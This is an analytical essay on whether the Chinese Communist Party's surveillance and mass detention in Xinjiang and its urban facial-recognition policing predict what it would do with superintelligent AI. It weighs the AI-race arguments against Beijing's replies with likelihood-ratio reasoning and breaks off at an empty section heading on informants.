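# Does China's Digital Repression Predict What It Would Do With Superintelligent AI?

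## The argument from present repression to future AI rule

The Chinese Communist Party (the CCP, or the Party) has governed China since 1949. It censors the internet, runs one of the largest surveillance systems in the world, and has used both against ethnic minorities, dissidents and ordinary critics. People who want democracies to stay ahead of China in AI often cite this record as a sign of what the Party would do with AI far stronger than today's. A good deal of policy depends on that inference, including American limits on selling advanced chips to China and decisions about how fast American companies should train new models.

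The Party has no political rivals, and voters cannot remove it. The courts answer to it, and the People's Liberation Army owes its loyalty to the Party rather than the state. Party committees sit inside ministries, universities and large companies. A small standing committee leads the Party under Xi Jinping, who has been general secretary since 2012. If these leaders decide to use a technology for policing, no judge, legislature or newspaper inside China can stop them, though money runs out and local officials delay carrying out orders.

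Superintelligent AI means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and research. Permanent entrenchment, which some writers call lock-in, means that a regime uses AI to make its rule practically impossible to reform or overthrow. So far, dictatorships have been vulnerable to the deaths of rulers, defections by officers and mass protests. Some people fear that sufficiently strong AI would let a government foresee each of these threats and deal with it in time.

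### What race proponents argue

Race proponents hold that democracies must reach the most powerful AI first and keep a lead over China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, has made the case at greatest length. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he describes "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system would be somewhat less capable than superintelligence, but he thinks it would be capable enough to upset the balance of power. He asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in a datacenter and to consider who owns it.

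He worries about AI being owned by anyone with access to the best systems, a strong political starting position or a history of repression. The Party worries him most, ahead of democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies, including his own. He argues that China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of the north-western region of Xinjiang. He concludes that the Party has "the clearest path to the AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". The main tools of such a regime would be swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with the government, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice better than any human adviser could give.

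Read strictly, this ranking does not explain why the Party represses people. Amodei adds that he has no animus toward China and that it is simply the country that most combines the three features. In his argument, the surveillance state is both evidence of what the Party is willing to do and a working apparatus of cameras, databases and police that stronger AI could be added to. The apparatus would matter even if the evidence about motive turned out to be weak.

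Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, relies more heavily on China's record. It cites facial recognition, biometric collection and monitoring of communications in Xinjiang, along with censorship, the hacking of companies and governments, and the sale of surveillance technology to other autocrats. It then describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese firms from copying American models, and democracies write the rules for AI. In the second, it has done neither, Chinese firms have caught up or pulled ahead, and the best models make automated repression possible at scale. Anthropic thinks that prompt action could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that such a lead would also make talks with China about AI safety more productive.

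In September, Amodei (2026) made a more military version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that mainly called for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because AI now does more of the work of building its successors, and that safety work needed time to catch up. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in each company, coordinating among companies in democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as anyone can verify compliance. But he would limit the slowdown because of China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects would either risk losing control of their AI or, if they avoided that, be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for instance with drones. Amodei therefore argues that American companies should slow by no more than their lead,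 and that Washington should keep restricting chips and chipmaking equipment so that the lead grows over the next three to five years.

Townhall's *China's Tech Tyranny* (2025), an opinion piece on a conservative American site, reaches a similar conclusion more bluntly. It says the Party has a long-term strategy to combine authoritarian government with technological primacy and to set the world's norms. *The CCP's Escalating Assault on Democracy and Human Rights* (2025), by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, shares the worry. It moves from the Party's restrictions on people in China to what it calls the "export of authoritarianism abroad", meaning the sale of surveillance tools to dozens of countries and the intimidation of dissidents living in democracies.

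### Beijing's reply

China's foreign ministry responded to the September essay within two days. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI, according to *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Guo gave a fuller answer a day later, reported in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Guo said that China takes the risks of AI seriously, had just issued the third version of its AI safety framework, and wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules. Guo added that no country or company could solve the problem alone.

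On 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay came out, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony". It was rejecting American accusations of industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Some coverage mistakenly presents this charge as a harsher reply to the essay. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States is pursuing such hegemony.

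State media went further than the diplomats. An editorial in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a longer news report, collects objections from Chinese researchers and commentators. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, says it is contradictory to ask China to cooperate on pacing while trying to widen the American lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out that cheap Chinese open models compete with Anthropic's products.

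Some Americans also suspect a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed rules for everyone. That is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the Party would abuse superintelligent AI. The official replies offer little on that question. Guo's two answers, as Xinhua reported them, do not mention Xinjiang, censorship or surveillance.

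Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, makes the same kind of inference about an American rival, judging what Anthropic would do with a permanent lead from what Liu thinks of it now. In a widely read post translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu asks readers to guess what society would look like if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever, and clearly expects them to picture a few companies holding most of the world's resources. (Liu also cuts short a hopeful passage about communism for fear that the censors would block it.)

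### From repression to AI rule in three steps

Bauschard agrees that the United States has to keep up with China, but he calls Amodei's case an incomplete chain. It argues that China could dominate the world because it is authoritarian and might lead in AI, which in Bauschard's view leaves out too many steps. His complaint that Amodei assumes China's AI would stay obedient seems unfair, since the passage Bauschard quotes raises the loss of control first. But his general point is useful, because the inference combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

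The first step in the argument is to infer China's motives from its repression. Outsiders can count cameras, detention sites and deleted posts, and they can read some of the orders behind them, but the reasons are harder to see. A government might build the same camera network because it expects an uprising, because it wants to know everything about everyone, or because a ministry had money to spend and vendors were promoting cameras.

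The argument next moves from the Party's motives at home to its conduct abroad. A party that will do anything to control its own citizens may or may not want to control those of other countries. Some scholars think the Party's foreign policy grows out of its worries at home. *China's Threat to Global Democracy*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that the Party feels endangered as an illiberal regime in a world led by a liberal power, and so tries to weaken democracies and make the world safe for autocracy. Someone could accept this account and still doubt that the Party's aims extend to conquest.

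The remaining step is to infer how the Party would act with superintelligent AI from how it acts under today's limits. Those limits include cost, technical error, foreign retaliation and, as both Amodei and Anthropic stress, the Party's dependence on people to carry out orders. What it does within them is a skewed sample of its behaviour. The limits may be hiding a much larger ambition, or superintelligent AI may remove the dangers that drive the repression.

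Some conclusions depend on only some of the three steps. Permanent entrenchment inside China doesn't depend on how China would act abroad, and Amodei treats it as a disaster in its own right, arguing that even if rival powers with equally strong AI held each other in check, each could repress its own population and be very hard to overthrow. Military domination of democracies also depends on the step about conduct abroad. If someone gives each step an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A race proponent can reply that the case for racing requires a probability far lower than 51%. If the loss would be permanent and worldwide, a one-in-ten chance might justify a great deal of effort to prevent it. The probability of the chain and the right policy are therefore separate questions, and people who argue about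 the policy often think they disagree about the probability.

### Two readings of the repression

Most of the dispute about motive is between two readings. The first, the insecurity reading, is that the Party represses because it fears losing power, so its repression depends on the threats it perceives. The second, the unlimited-control reading, is that the Party wants as much control as its means allow, whatever the threat.

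The two readings predict different patterns. If the insecurity reading is right, crackdowns should follow shocks such as riots, attacks or the fall of a friendly regime elsewhere. They should fall hardest on groups that the leaders consider dangerous, and ease at least somewhat when the danger passes. If the unlimited-control reading is right, controls should spread whenever technology makes them cheaper, reach people who threaten nobody, and stay in place after the original excuse has gone. Their spread should be limited only by money and competence, because the leaders would never decide that they had enough control.

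The insecurity reading is also worrying. *China's Threat to Global Democracy* draws an alarming conclusion from a version of it, in which the Party is both convinced that its model is superior and deeply anxious. A frightened regime has strong reason to want permanent entrenchment, because that would end its fear. It may also see threats where there are none. The unlimited-control reading does not necessarily imply that the Party would seek world conquest, because a party could want total control of China and have little interest in governing other countries.

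The two readings can also both be partly true. One leader may be more fearful than the last, and an agency that grew in response to a real threat may keep growing out of habit. Treating the readings as rivals is a simplification, but it makes it possible to ask which one a given fact favours, and by how much.

### How far a fact should move belief

The tool for that question is the likelihood ratio: how probable an observation is under one hypothesis, divided by how probable it is under the other. To update, multiply the odds held beforehand by the ratio:

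new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone considers the two readings equally likely, then learns that the Party closely watches known dissidents. If, purely for illustration, the probability of such surveillance were 0.9 under the unlimited-control reading and 0.8 under the insecurity reading, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. Even odds would become 1.125 to 1. The observation may be shocking, but it would raise the probability of the unlimited-control reading only from 50% to 1.125 / 2.125, or about 53%.

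Now suppose they learn that some government kept an expensive system of controls running for years after the threat behind it had vanished, and that the probability of this is 0.6 under the unlimited-control reading and 0.2 under the insecurity reading. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 and belief in the unlimited-control reading rises to 75%. This observation was less likely than the first under either reading, but it is much stronger evidence because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters.

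An act's severity does not enter the calculation. A cruelty that is equally likely under both readings has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so is not evidence for either, though it should still count in judging the Party morally and in deciding what power it should be allowed to have. Weak evidence adds up slowly. It takes ten independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.125, to move from even odds to above 75%. Ten news stories about the same police database are not independent, and together they are much closer to one observation than to ten.

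The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. Someone who starts with only a 20% belief in unlimited control has odds of 1 to 4, and the observation with a ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 4, or 43%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still disagree about the Party afterwards. They should at least agree on which facts to look for. Both readings predict surveillance and censorship, so it is more informative to learn what prompted each system, whom it left alone, what the Party gave up to maintain it, and whether anyone ever switched it off.

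## Surveillance and mass detention in Xinjiang

Xinjiang is the harshest example that race proponents cite. It is also one of the best documented, through leaks, satellite images and the accounts of former detainees. The region covers a sixth of China's territory and has 26 million people, of whom about 45% are Uyghur and about 42% are Han Chinese, the national majority. In 1953 Uyghurs made up more than 75% of the population and Han Chinese 7%. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), traces the crackdown to riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, in July 2009 and to later attacks in other Chinese cities, which killed scores of people. In 2014 the government launched a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism. In August 2016 the Party moved Chen Quanguo from running Tibet to be Xinjiang's party secretary. Mass detention began the following spring.

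### How the police platform worked

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police computer system that pools records on everyone in Xinjiang and picks out people for officers to investigate. The most detailed account is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officers used to communicate with the platform and hired a Berlin security company to analyse its code. The researchers could see what information officers had to collect and what triggered an investigation, but they never logged in to the live system and could not see how the central computers processed the data.

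The platform collected data from machines and officials. Cameras, some with facial recognition, supplied images, and devices called wifi sniffers recorded the unique addresses of phones and computers. Checkpoints and the entry desks of housing compounds and schools sent records of who had passed. The platform also drew on parcel deliveries and electricity use. Officials entered other details during home visits or street stops, including a person's height, blood type and car colour, and the system linked all this data to a national identity number. Under the same campaign, the authorities took DNA samples, fingerprints and iris scans from all residents aged 12 to 65.

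The software then checked the records for anything unusual. Much of this checking appears to have relied on simple rules. One rule flagged people for investigation if they drove a car registered to someone else. Others flagged people who used more electricity than normal, left their home district without permission or stayed abroad too long. Officers also had a list of 36 "person types" to give special attention. It included unofficial imams, parents with more children than the rules allowed, people who had given up their smartphones, and people who avoided their neighbours and seldom used the front door. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, which people use to get around censorship.

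When the platform found a match, it sent an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone, giving the person's name, identity number and telephone number and describing the problem. The officer questioned the person or their relatives, and sometimes searched the person's phone. The officer also filled in a form on family members, bank accounts and foreign contacts, and recorded whether the person needed further investigation. Because the platform treated a link to a suspect as suspicious in itself, one inquiry could lead to several more. The platform also sent live warnings to some checkpoints and produced lists of people for officials to consider for detention.

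A former teacher whom Human Rights Watch calls Inzhu said that officials found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that it came preinstalled on phones in the country where he was living, and she sent him the receipt to prove it. Shortly afterwards, she said, the authorities took him to a camp.

Most of the behaviour on these lists has no clear connection with terrorism, and Human Rights Watch concluded that gathering information against real terrorists was not a central goal of the system. This supports the unlimited-control reading, but less strongly than it seems to, because police who expect an attack and cannot tell who is planning it also have a reason to watch everyone. A government worried about militants abroad would also be expected to monitor foreign travel and foreign contacts.

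### The labour behind it

The conditions were crude, and acting on them took a very large number of people. From 2014 Xinjiang sent 200,000 officials from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit households regularly and report on them. In October 2016 it added a programme called "Becoming Family", which requires officials to stay in Muslim homes. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families could refuse. ChinaFile's *China's Government Has Ordered a Million Citizens to Occupy Uighur Homes* (2018) gives a much higher figure of one million for the people involved.

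Checkpoints also needed staff. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) reports that in the summer of 2019 Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, set off an alarm when she scanned her identity card and face at a shopping mall, and guards pulled her aside. She usually said that she had left her card at home and acted like a rich Han student who could not be bothered with face scans, but this time she forgot. The platform collected data on Han residents too, but her trick makes sense only if guards treated them more leniently. This selectivity favours the insecurity reading.

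Interrogation took still more labour. Several former detainees told OHCHR about long sessions in police stations before officers sent them to a camp. According to a leaked speech, the justice ministry picked 1,500 officers from across China in 2017 to help in Xinjiang's prisons. The IJOP app scored officials on how well they did their tasks, and the authorities detained officials they thought disloyal. One official lamented that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red to keep up with the platform. Human Rights Watch questioned how long Xinjiang could sustain the effort.

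All this work shows how much the leaders cared about Xinjiang, but not why, since it would be a high priority under both readings. The Party detained people on a huge scale with fairly simple software and a great many officials, contrary to the common picture of AI running the repression there.

### How many people

The Chinese government has never published the number of people in the camps. It told a UN committee that it could not give one because people were "continuously coming and going". ChinaFile's *Where Did the One Million Figure for Detentions in Xinjiang's Camps Come From?* (2019) examines how researchers arrived at one million without an official total. Some used documents on who was in custody in particular counties and townships to calculate the share of people detained there. OHCHR cites such estimates, which put 10% to 20% of minority adults in those places in some form of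 detention in 2017 and 2018. The weakness of this method is that it extrapolates from places whose records leaked, which may not be typical. Other researchers worked from satellite images and government tenders.

The Xinjiang Police Files, a cache of internal police documents and photographs that became public in May 2022, include spreadsheets on about 286,000 people, nearly the whole population of Konasheher, a county in southern Xinjiang. Between 12.3% and 12.7% of the county's minority adults were in some form of detention in 2018. A million detainees across Xinjiang would be about 8% of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, which is roughly compatible with the county figure because the 13 million includes children. The files also contain photographs of armed guards inside the camps and an instruction that reportedly allowed guards to shoot escapees dead. OHCHR did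 not base any finding on a leaked document alone, but it judged a number of documents from this and earlier leaks highly likely to be authentic.

Zhao Kezhi, then minister of public security, discussed the detentions in an internal speech on 15 June 2018. ChinaFile's *Public Security Minister's Speech Describes Xi Jinping's Direction of Mass Detentions* (2022) finds new support in the transcript for estimates of one to two million detainees. It also finds that Xi knew about the campaign and actively backed both it and further spending on detention facilities and staff. The camps are therefore evidence about the national leadership as well as Chen.

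At the same time, Xinjiang's courts were sentencing more people, and more harshly. Official figures collected by OHCHR show that they sentenced 30,595 people in 2016, of whom 8,136 (27%) received more than five years in prison, life imprisonment or death. In 2017 they sentenced 99,326 people, of whom 86,655 (87%) received such sentences. The figures cover all crimes, and nobody outside the government can separate out the political and religious cases.

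The Xinjiang Victims Database, which documents individual detainees, estimates in *Life after prison?* (2026) that courts have imprisoned about half a million people in the mass sentencing that began in 2017. The estimate is based on court statistics, the number and size of the prisons, and local records. In three southern townships with detailed records from 2018 or 2019, 4.8% of all residents were in prison. Applying a rounded 5% to the 9.2 million Uyghurs of southern Xinjiang gives 460,000. Some prisoners were very young. Rahile Omer, who was detained at 14, reportedly died in a women's prison at 23 while serving a 12-year sentence, according to Human Rights Watch's *Reported Death of Uyghur Woman Detained Since Age 14* (2026).

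### Beijing's explanation

The Chinese government says it has dealt with terrorism and separatism in Xinjiang according to law. The New Lines Institute's *The Evolution of China’s ‘Preventive Counterterrorism’ in Xinjiang* sets out the official defence, which is that the state detects early signs of radicalisation and educates people at risk before they attack anyone. In a 2019 white paper, officials said that since 2014 they had broken up 1,588 violent gangs, arrested 12,995 terrorists and seized 2,052 explosive devices. They described the camps as vocational training centres that were "schools by nature" and said trainees could leave whenever they liked. They also say that Xinjiang has had no terrorist incident since 2016.

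Some of this has a real basis. The Turkistan Islamic Party, a Uyghur militant group, claimed responsibility for attacks in Urumqi and Beijing, and some Uyghurs joined armed groups in Syria and Afghanistan. It is unclear how much of the violence inside Xinjiang was connected to foreign groups. Human Rights Watch says some of it may have started from local or even personal grievances, and that the government tightly controls information about it.

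The description of the camps as schools is false. OHCHR interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang, 26 of whom had been detainees or staff in its facilities. None of the former camp detainees it interviewed could leave, even for a visit home, and none saw a lawyer. They generally spent two to 18 months inside, and nobody told them at the start how long they would be held. Officials sent people there because they had foreign connections or had downloaded WhatsApp, or to fill a quota. A leaked list of 311 detainees from Karakax, another southern county, gives reasons that include wearing a veil, having too many children and applying for a passport but not leaving the country. After months in custody, some detainees had to pick their own offence from a list of more than 70. Xinjiang did not amend its regulations to authorise the centres until October 2018, a year and a half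 after the wave of detentions began.

The number of detainees is also out of proportion to the threat that Beijing describes. Even if all 12,995 people it counts as terrorists were guilty, a million camp detainees would be 77 for every terrorist. OHCHR would not endorse any total, but it found a pattern of large-scale arbitrary detention, at least from 2017 to 2019, that may amount to crimes against humanity. Beijing rejected OHCHR's report.

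None of this proves that the leaders did not fear terrorism, because a government can fear terrorism and still lie about its response.

### Why 2017?

In *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression*, Greitens, Lee and Yazici argue that the Party's fear of terrorism helps explain the timing of the crackdown. Strike Hard had been running since 2014, but only in early 2017 did the Party turn to collective detention and mass re-education and step up its pressure on Uyghurs abroad. Most explanations had stressed causes inside China, such as ethnic unrest, a new policy towards minorities or Chen's arrival. The paper adds a foreign cause, arguing that China's leaders came to believe Uyghurs were becoming involved with Islamist militants in South-East Asia and the Middle East, and so saw Xinjiang as more vulnerable to terrorism. On this account, they responded with preventive repression, meaning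 surveillance and detention intended to stop opposition before it forms.

Their argument is about what the leaders perceived, so it could be right even if the danger was small. They don't present it as the whole explanation. In comments in The China Project's *Taking China’s counterterrorism narrative — but also the scale of arbitrary detentions — seriously* (2020), Greitens says that these perceptions "also" helped bring about the change. *Understanding China’s 'Preventive Repression' in Xinjiang* (2020), a shorter article by the same three, argues that the United States has to take Beijing's security concerns seriously if it wants progress on human rights in China.

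The police app's design fits their account. One of its functions concerned "prevention of people from returning from abroad", which Human Rights Watch connects with worry about returning jihadists. But Chen's arrival fits the timing about as well. He had come from Tibet a few months before the change, and he introduced the same dense network of street-corner police posts he had used there. Tibet had seen large protests in 2008 but had no jihadist movement, so fear of Islamist militants cannot be why he used the posts there. This counts against terrorism as the main motive, but much less against the insecurity reading, because the Party had reason to fear unrest in Tibet too.

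The more serious objection is that the campaign looks like forced assimilation. Yalkun Uluyol, a Uyghur researcher whose father disappeared into custody in 2018, makes this point in SBS News' *Satellite imagery reveals 'one of the largest detention campaigns since WWII'* (2026). He says schools had been moving from Uyghur to bilingual teaching and then to Chinese, and the state had long restricted religion before it began to criminalise ordinary worship in 2016. A scare about foreign militants may explain why the Party escalated when it did, but not why the camps taught Mandarin and made people criticise themselves, or why officials treated beards and large families as grounds for detention.

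Ideology might explain the controls in Xinjiang. The Party has kept political files on citizens and tied them to their registered homes since the Mao era. Many of the controls on movement lapsed after the economic reforms of 1979. Human Rights Watch argues that technology has let the authorities in Xinjiang bring them back selectively, stopping suspects at checkpoints while other workers travel freely. The unlimited-control reading predicts that old controls would return once technology made them practical.

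The Party did not revive these methods with the same force everywhere. Police across China were planning or building surveillance systems of the same basic design, but Xinjiang went furthest, and no other region had taken DNA and other biometrics from an entire population on such a scale. The choice of Xinjiang is the best evidence in this episode for reading the repression as a product of the Party's insecurity. If the Party had simply wanted as much control as money and technology allowed, the rich coastal provinces would have been an easier place to start than a poor and remote region.

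### After the camps

In December 2019 Xinjiang's governor, Shohrat Zakir, announced that all the trainees had completed their studies, but research suggests that mass detention continued. The China Project's *380 detention camps identified in Xinjiang, showing continued mass incarceration* (2020) reports on a satellite survey by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which found that a handful of low-security sites had closed but that there were more prison-like compounds than ever. Robinson and Mann (2021), in *Have Any of Xinjiang's Detention Facilities Closed?*, measured the light that detention sites gave off at night and concluded that the overwhelming majority were still active. Amnesty International's *The debate around the evolution of the internment camp system* cautions that the authorities may have closed a camp because it had fewer inmates or because they had built a new prison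 to replace it.

With several more years of evidence, the Xinjiang Victims Database concludes that the authorities had largely closed the camps by late 2019, and it has documented more than 1,000 releases. The findings are compatible if the authorities sent some detainees home and others to prison while the prisons grew. The releases favour the insecurity reading a little, since a government that wanted as much control as possible had no obvious reason to release people it already held. Foreign criticism and the cost of the camps could also explain the releases, and what seems to be a significant minority of those released were free only briefly.

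Many more people stayed in prison. Human Rights Watch (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands are still there. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum estimated that more than half a million Uyghurs were in prisons or detention centres, according to Radio Free Asia's *China has half a million Uyghurs in prison or detention* (2025). The Xinjiang Victims Database calculates a lower bound of about 171,000 people still in prison at the start of 2026 and 119,000 at the start of 2027. It applies the lengths of some 13,500 documented sentences to its figure of 460,000 prisoners and assumes that everyone is released on time. The calculation leaves out northern Xinjiang, other ethnic groups and people sentenced from 2020 on, so the true number is probably much higher.

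The Financial Times instead measured detention capacity and found room for about 627,000 people without overcrowding, according to Campaign for Uyghurs' *New Research Exposes China’s Evolving Uyghur Genocide Strategy* (2026), a press release from an advocacy group. Some of those places may be empty.

A ten-year sentence from 2017 is weak evidence of what the leaders fear in 2026, although they could have announced a mass pardon and have not. Whether prisoners are released when their sentences end is better evidence. The Xinjiang Victims Database receives few reports of this, but more of them describe releases on schedule than extensions. Eight of the 20 people on a courier-training list published in 2025 were former prisoners from Konasheher. But one court gave Ismayil Sidiq, a farmer already serving ten years, another 11 years for acts that included praying in secret and refusing to write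 a "thought report".

Officials' decisions since 2019 reveal more about motive because, by Beijing's own account, there have been no terrorist attacks in that time. A former police officer who served until 2023 described quotas for pre-emptive detention, under which police held people for days or weeks. Human Rights Watch finds that mass surveillance and travel restrictions continue, and that national leaders visiting Xinjiang still name "social stability" as a priority.

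Xinjiang resembles the earlier example of a government that keeps costly controls after a threat has vanished, where the illustrative likelihood ratio was 3. But Beijing credits the controls with producing the calm, and leaders who believe that would be reluctant to remove them even if fear were their only motive. If this raises the probability of keeping the controls under the insecurity reading from 0.2 to 0.4, and the probability under the unlimited-control reading stays at 0.6, the ratio falls to 1.5. Someone who began with even odds should then give the unlimited-control reading a probability of only 60%.

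Labour transfers, in which officials move people into jobs away from home, are harder to interpret. Beijing presents them as poverty relief, while OHCHR saw indications of coercion. The Holocaust Museum's researchers counted three million Uyghurs in forced labour in 2023. The Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region's *Four Years After Landmark UN Assessment, Uyghur Forced Labour Persists* (2026) refers to evidence that state-imposed forced labour has intensified since 2022. A programme of that size must include many people under no suspicion, which favours the unlimited-control reading. But it also supplies factories and farms with workers, so the government has an economic reason to expand it under either reading.

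Boarding schools provide stronger evidence. According to the Campaign for Uyghurs release, the researcher Adrian Zenz found that they expanded rapidly after 2018 and that directives in 2021 and 2022 extended them to preschool-age children. By 2024, about 90% of the children in one southern county were in such schools. Some of the early growth may have served to house children whose parents were in custody. The Xinjiang Victims Database estimates that more than 140,000 children in southern Xinjiang were separated from their parents in 2017 and 2018, largely because of detention. But the need to house these children cannot explain why the policy was extended to younger children after most of the camps had closed. In 2026, a new national law on "ethnic unity" gave existing assimilation policies a firmer legal basis.

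The schooling of small children away from home favours the reading that the Party wants unlimited control more than anything else it has done in Xinjiang since 2019, because a four-year-old poses no threat. The policy could still come from fear of separatism, which the Party classes with terrorism and extremism as the "three evil forces". Leaders who think that Uyghur identity breeds separatism would want to change the next generation before it grows up, and would have no reason to stop while Uyghurs remained a distinct people, however few attacks there were.

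## Facial recognition and informants in Chinese city policing

Most people in China live far from Xinjiang and encounter state surveillance through cameras above crossings, face scanners at the gates of their housing compounds, and neighbourhood workers with phone apps. Police also use this equipment to catch thieves and illegally parked cars, so its political purpose is harder to judge than in Xinjiang. But hundreds of cities buy their own systems at different times, so researchers can test what prompts the purchases.

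### Cameras, databases and neighbourhood grids

Skynet, a national project that began in 2011, puts video cameras in busy public places. In 2017 a state magazine boasted of 20 million cameras. There is no official total, but most outside estimates are in the hundreds of millions, according to *The party's AI*, a report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. During the 2010s police forces linked cameras to facial-recognition software, phone trackers and biometric databases so that officers could identify the people they filmed. In 2020 the police ministry's newspaper reported that the system in Hangzhou, a large eastern city, had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes.

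Many cities now feed this information into a "city brain", a control centre that combines data from different departments. The one in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, opened in 2018 and tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to breaches of rubbish rules. By 2021 it had access to at least 290,000 cameras. Townships and neighbourhoods run smaller platforms beneath it. In 2023 one Pudong town, Zhangjiang, asked suppliers for software that would detect illegal parking and raise an alarm when crowds gathered, without specifying which crowds should trigger it.

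Neighbourhood staff report information that cameras miss. Political scientist Minxin Pei describes this system, called "grid management", in an interview with Cheung (2024), *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*. Officials divide a city into grids of about 1,000 people, or 300 households. An attendant patrols each grid and uses a phone app to report problems with safety, traffic, sanitation or "social stability". Supervisors deal with these problems or pass them upwards. Attendants can report a grievance before anyone protests about it. Covering the whole country would take about 1.4 million attendants. Pei calls the system a work in progress, because the attendants need to be paid and their reports are difficult to combine.

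### What police bought after unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether unrest leads police to buy facial recognition, and whether buying it curbs unrest. They took 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 by police and other public security bodies. They compared prefectures (roughly, cities and their surroundings) quarter by quarter.

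Because rich, fast-growing cities might have both more protests and more money for cameras, the economists compared each prefecture with itself over time, subtracted the national trend, and adjusted for local income, population and government revenue. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher before the unrest, and the effect faded afterwards. This suggests police were mostly reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

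To test whether unrest caused the purchases, they also used the weather. A thunderstorm can affect whether people protest, but it has no obvious direct effect on whether police buy software three months later. Since weather matters only when people are ready to protest, they combined 18 local weather measurements with whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China that day. A statistical procedure picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest. When they counted only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The method would fail if bad weather changed police buying in some other way, such as by hurting a city's finances, but adjusting for revenue made almost no difference.

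Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of their recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues found that weather that usually favours unrest had less effect in places that had already bought more facial recognition. An extra standard deviation of past purchases weakened this effect by about a quarter, and a larger combined stock of facial recognition and cameras weakened it by more than half. Cameras alone made no difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, so the result probably does not just reflect well-run cities adopting new technology.

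This evidence is weaker than the evidence on buying. In two of the four versions of the main calculation, the result is significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. In average weather, more facial recognition was associated with almost no reduction in unrest, so the technology seems to have limited surges in unrest without making cities calmer in general. The data also include only unrest that news outlets reported, so heavier censorship could look like calm. The economists reply that China's censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that they found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

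The suppliers benefited from police contracts. Beraja and colleagues call a police contract politically motivated if it followed a quarter with above-median unrest, so they infer the motive from the timing. In the two years after winning their first such contract, firms produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%, and about five of the ten were for commercial customers. These firms were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contracts came from other public bodies in places with similar unrest. Firms without contracts did not appear to be harmed. The economists conclude that AI and autocracy can strengthen each other in China, but they do not claim that the country's stability depends mainly on AI.

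The timing of the purchases fits the insecurity reading, which predicts that controls follow shocks. It doesn't exclude the unlimited-control reading, because a government that wanted to watch everyone on a limited budget might start with the gaps a protest had exposed. The study also subtracts the national trend, which removes the evidence that matters most for the unlimited-control reading, a steady rise in police purchases across China from 2013. The results can explain why one city bought more than another in a particular quarter, but not why purchases rose nationwide. The main analysis also covers only local buyers, who may have worried more about their careers than about the survival of the Party.

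Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of this pattern is 0.9 under the insecurity reading and 0.6 under the unlimited-control reading. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67, and someone who starts at even odds should lower their belief in unlimited control to 40%. That would cancel the rise from 50% to 60% based on the controls that stayed in place in Xinjiang.

### Fifteen million informants

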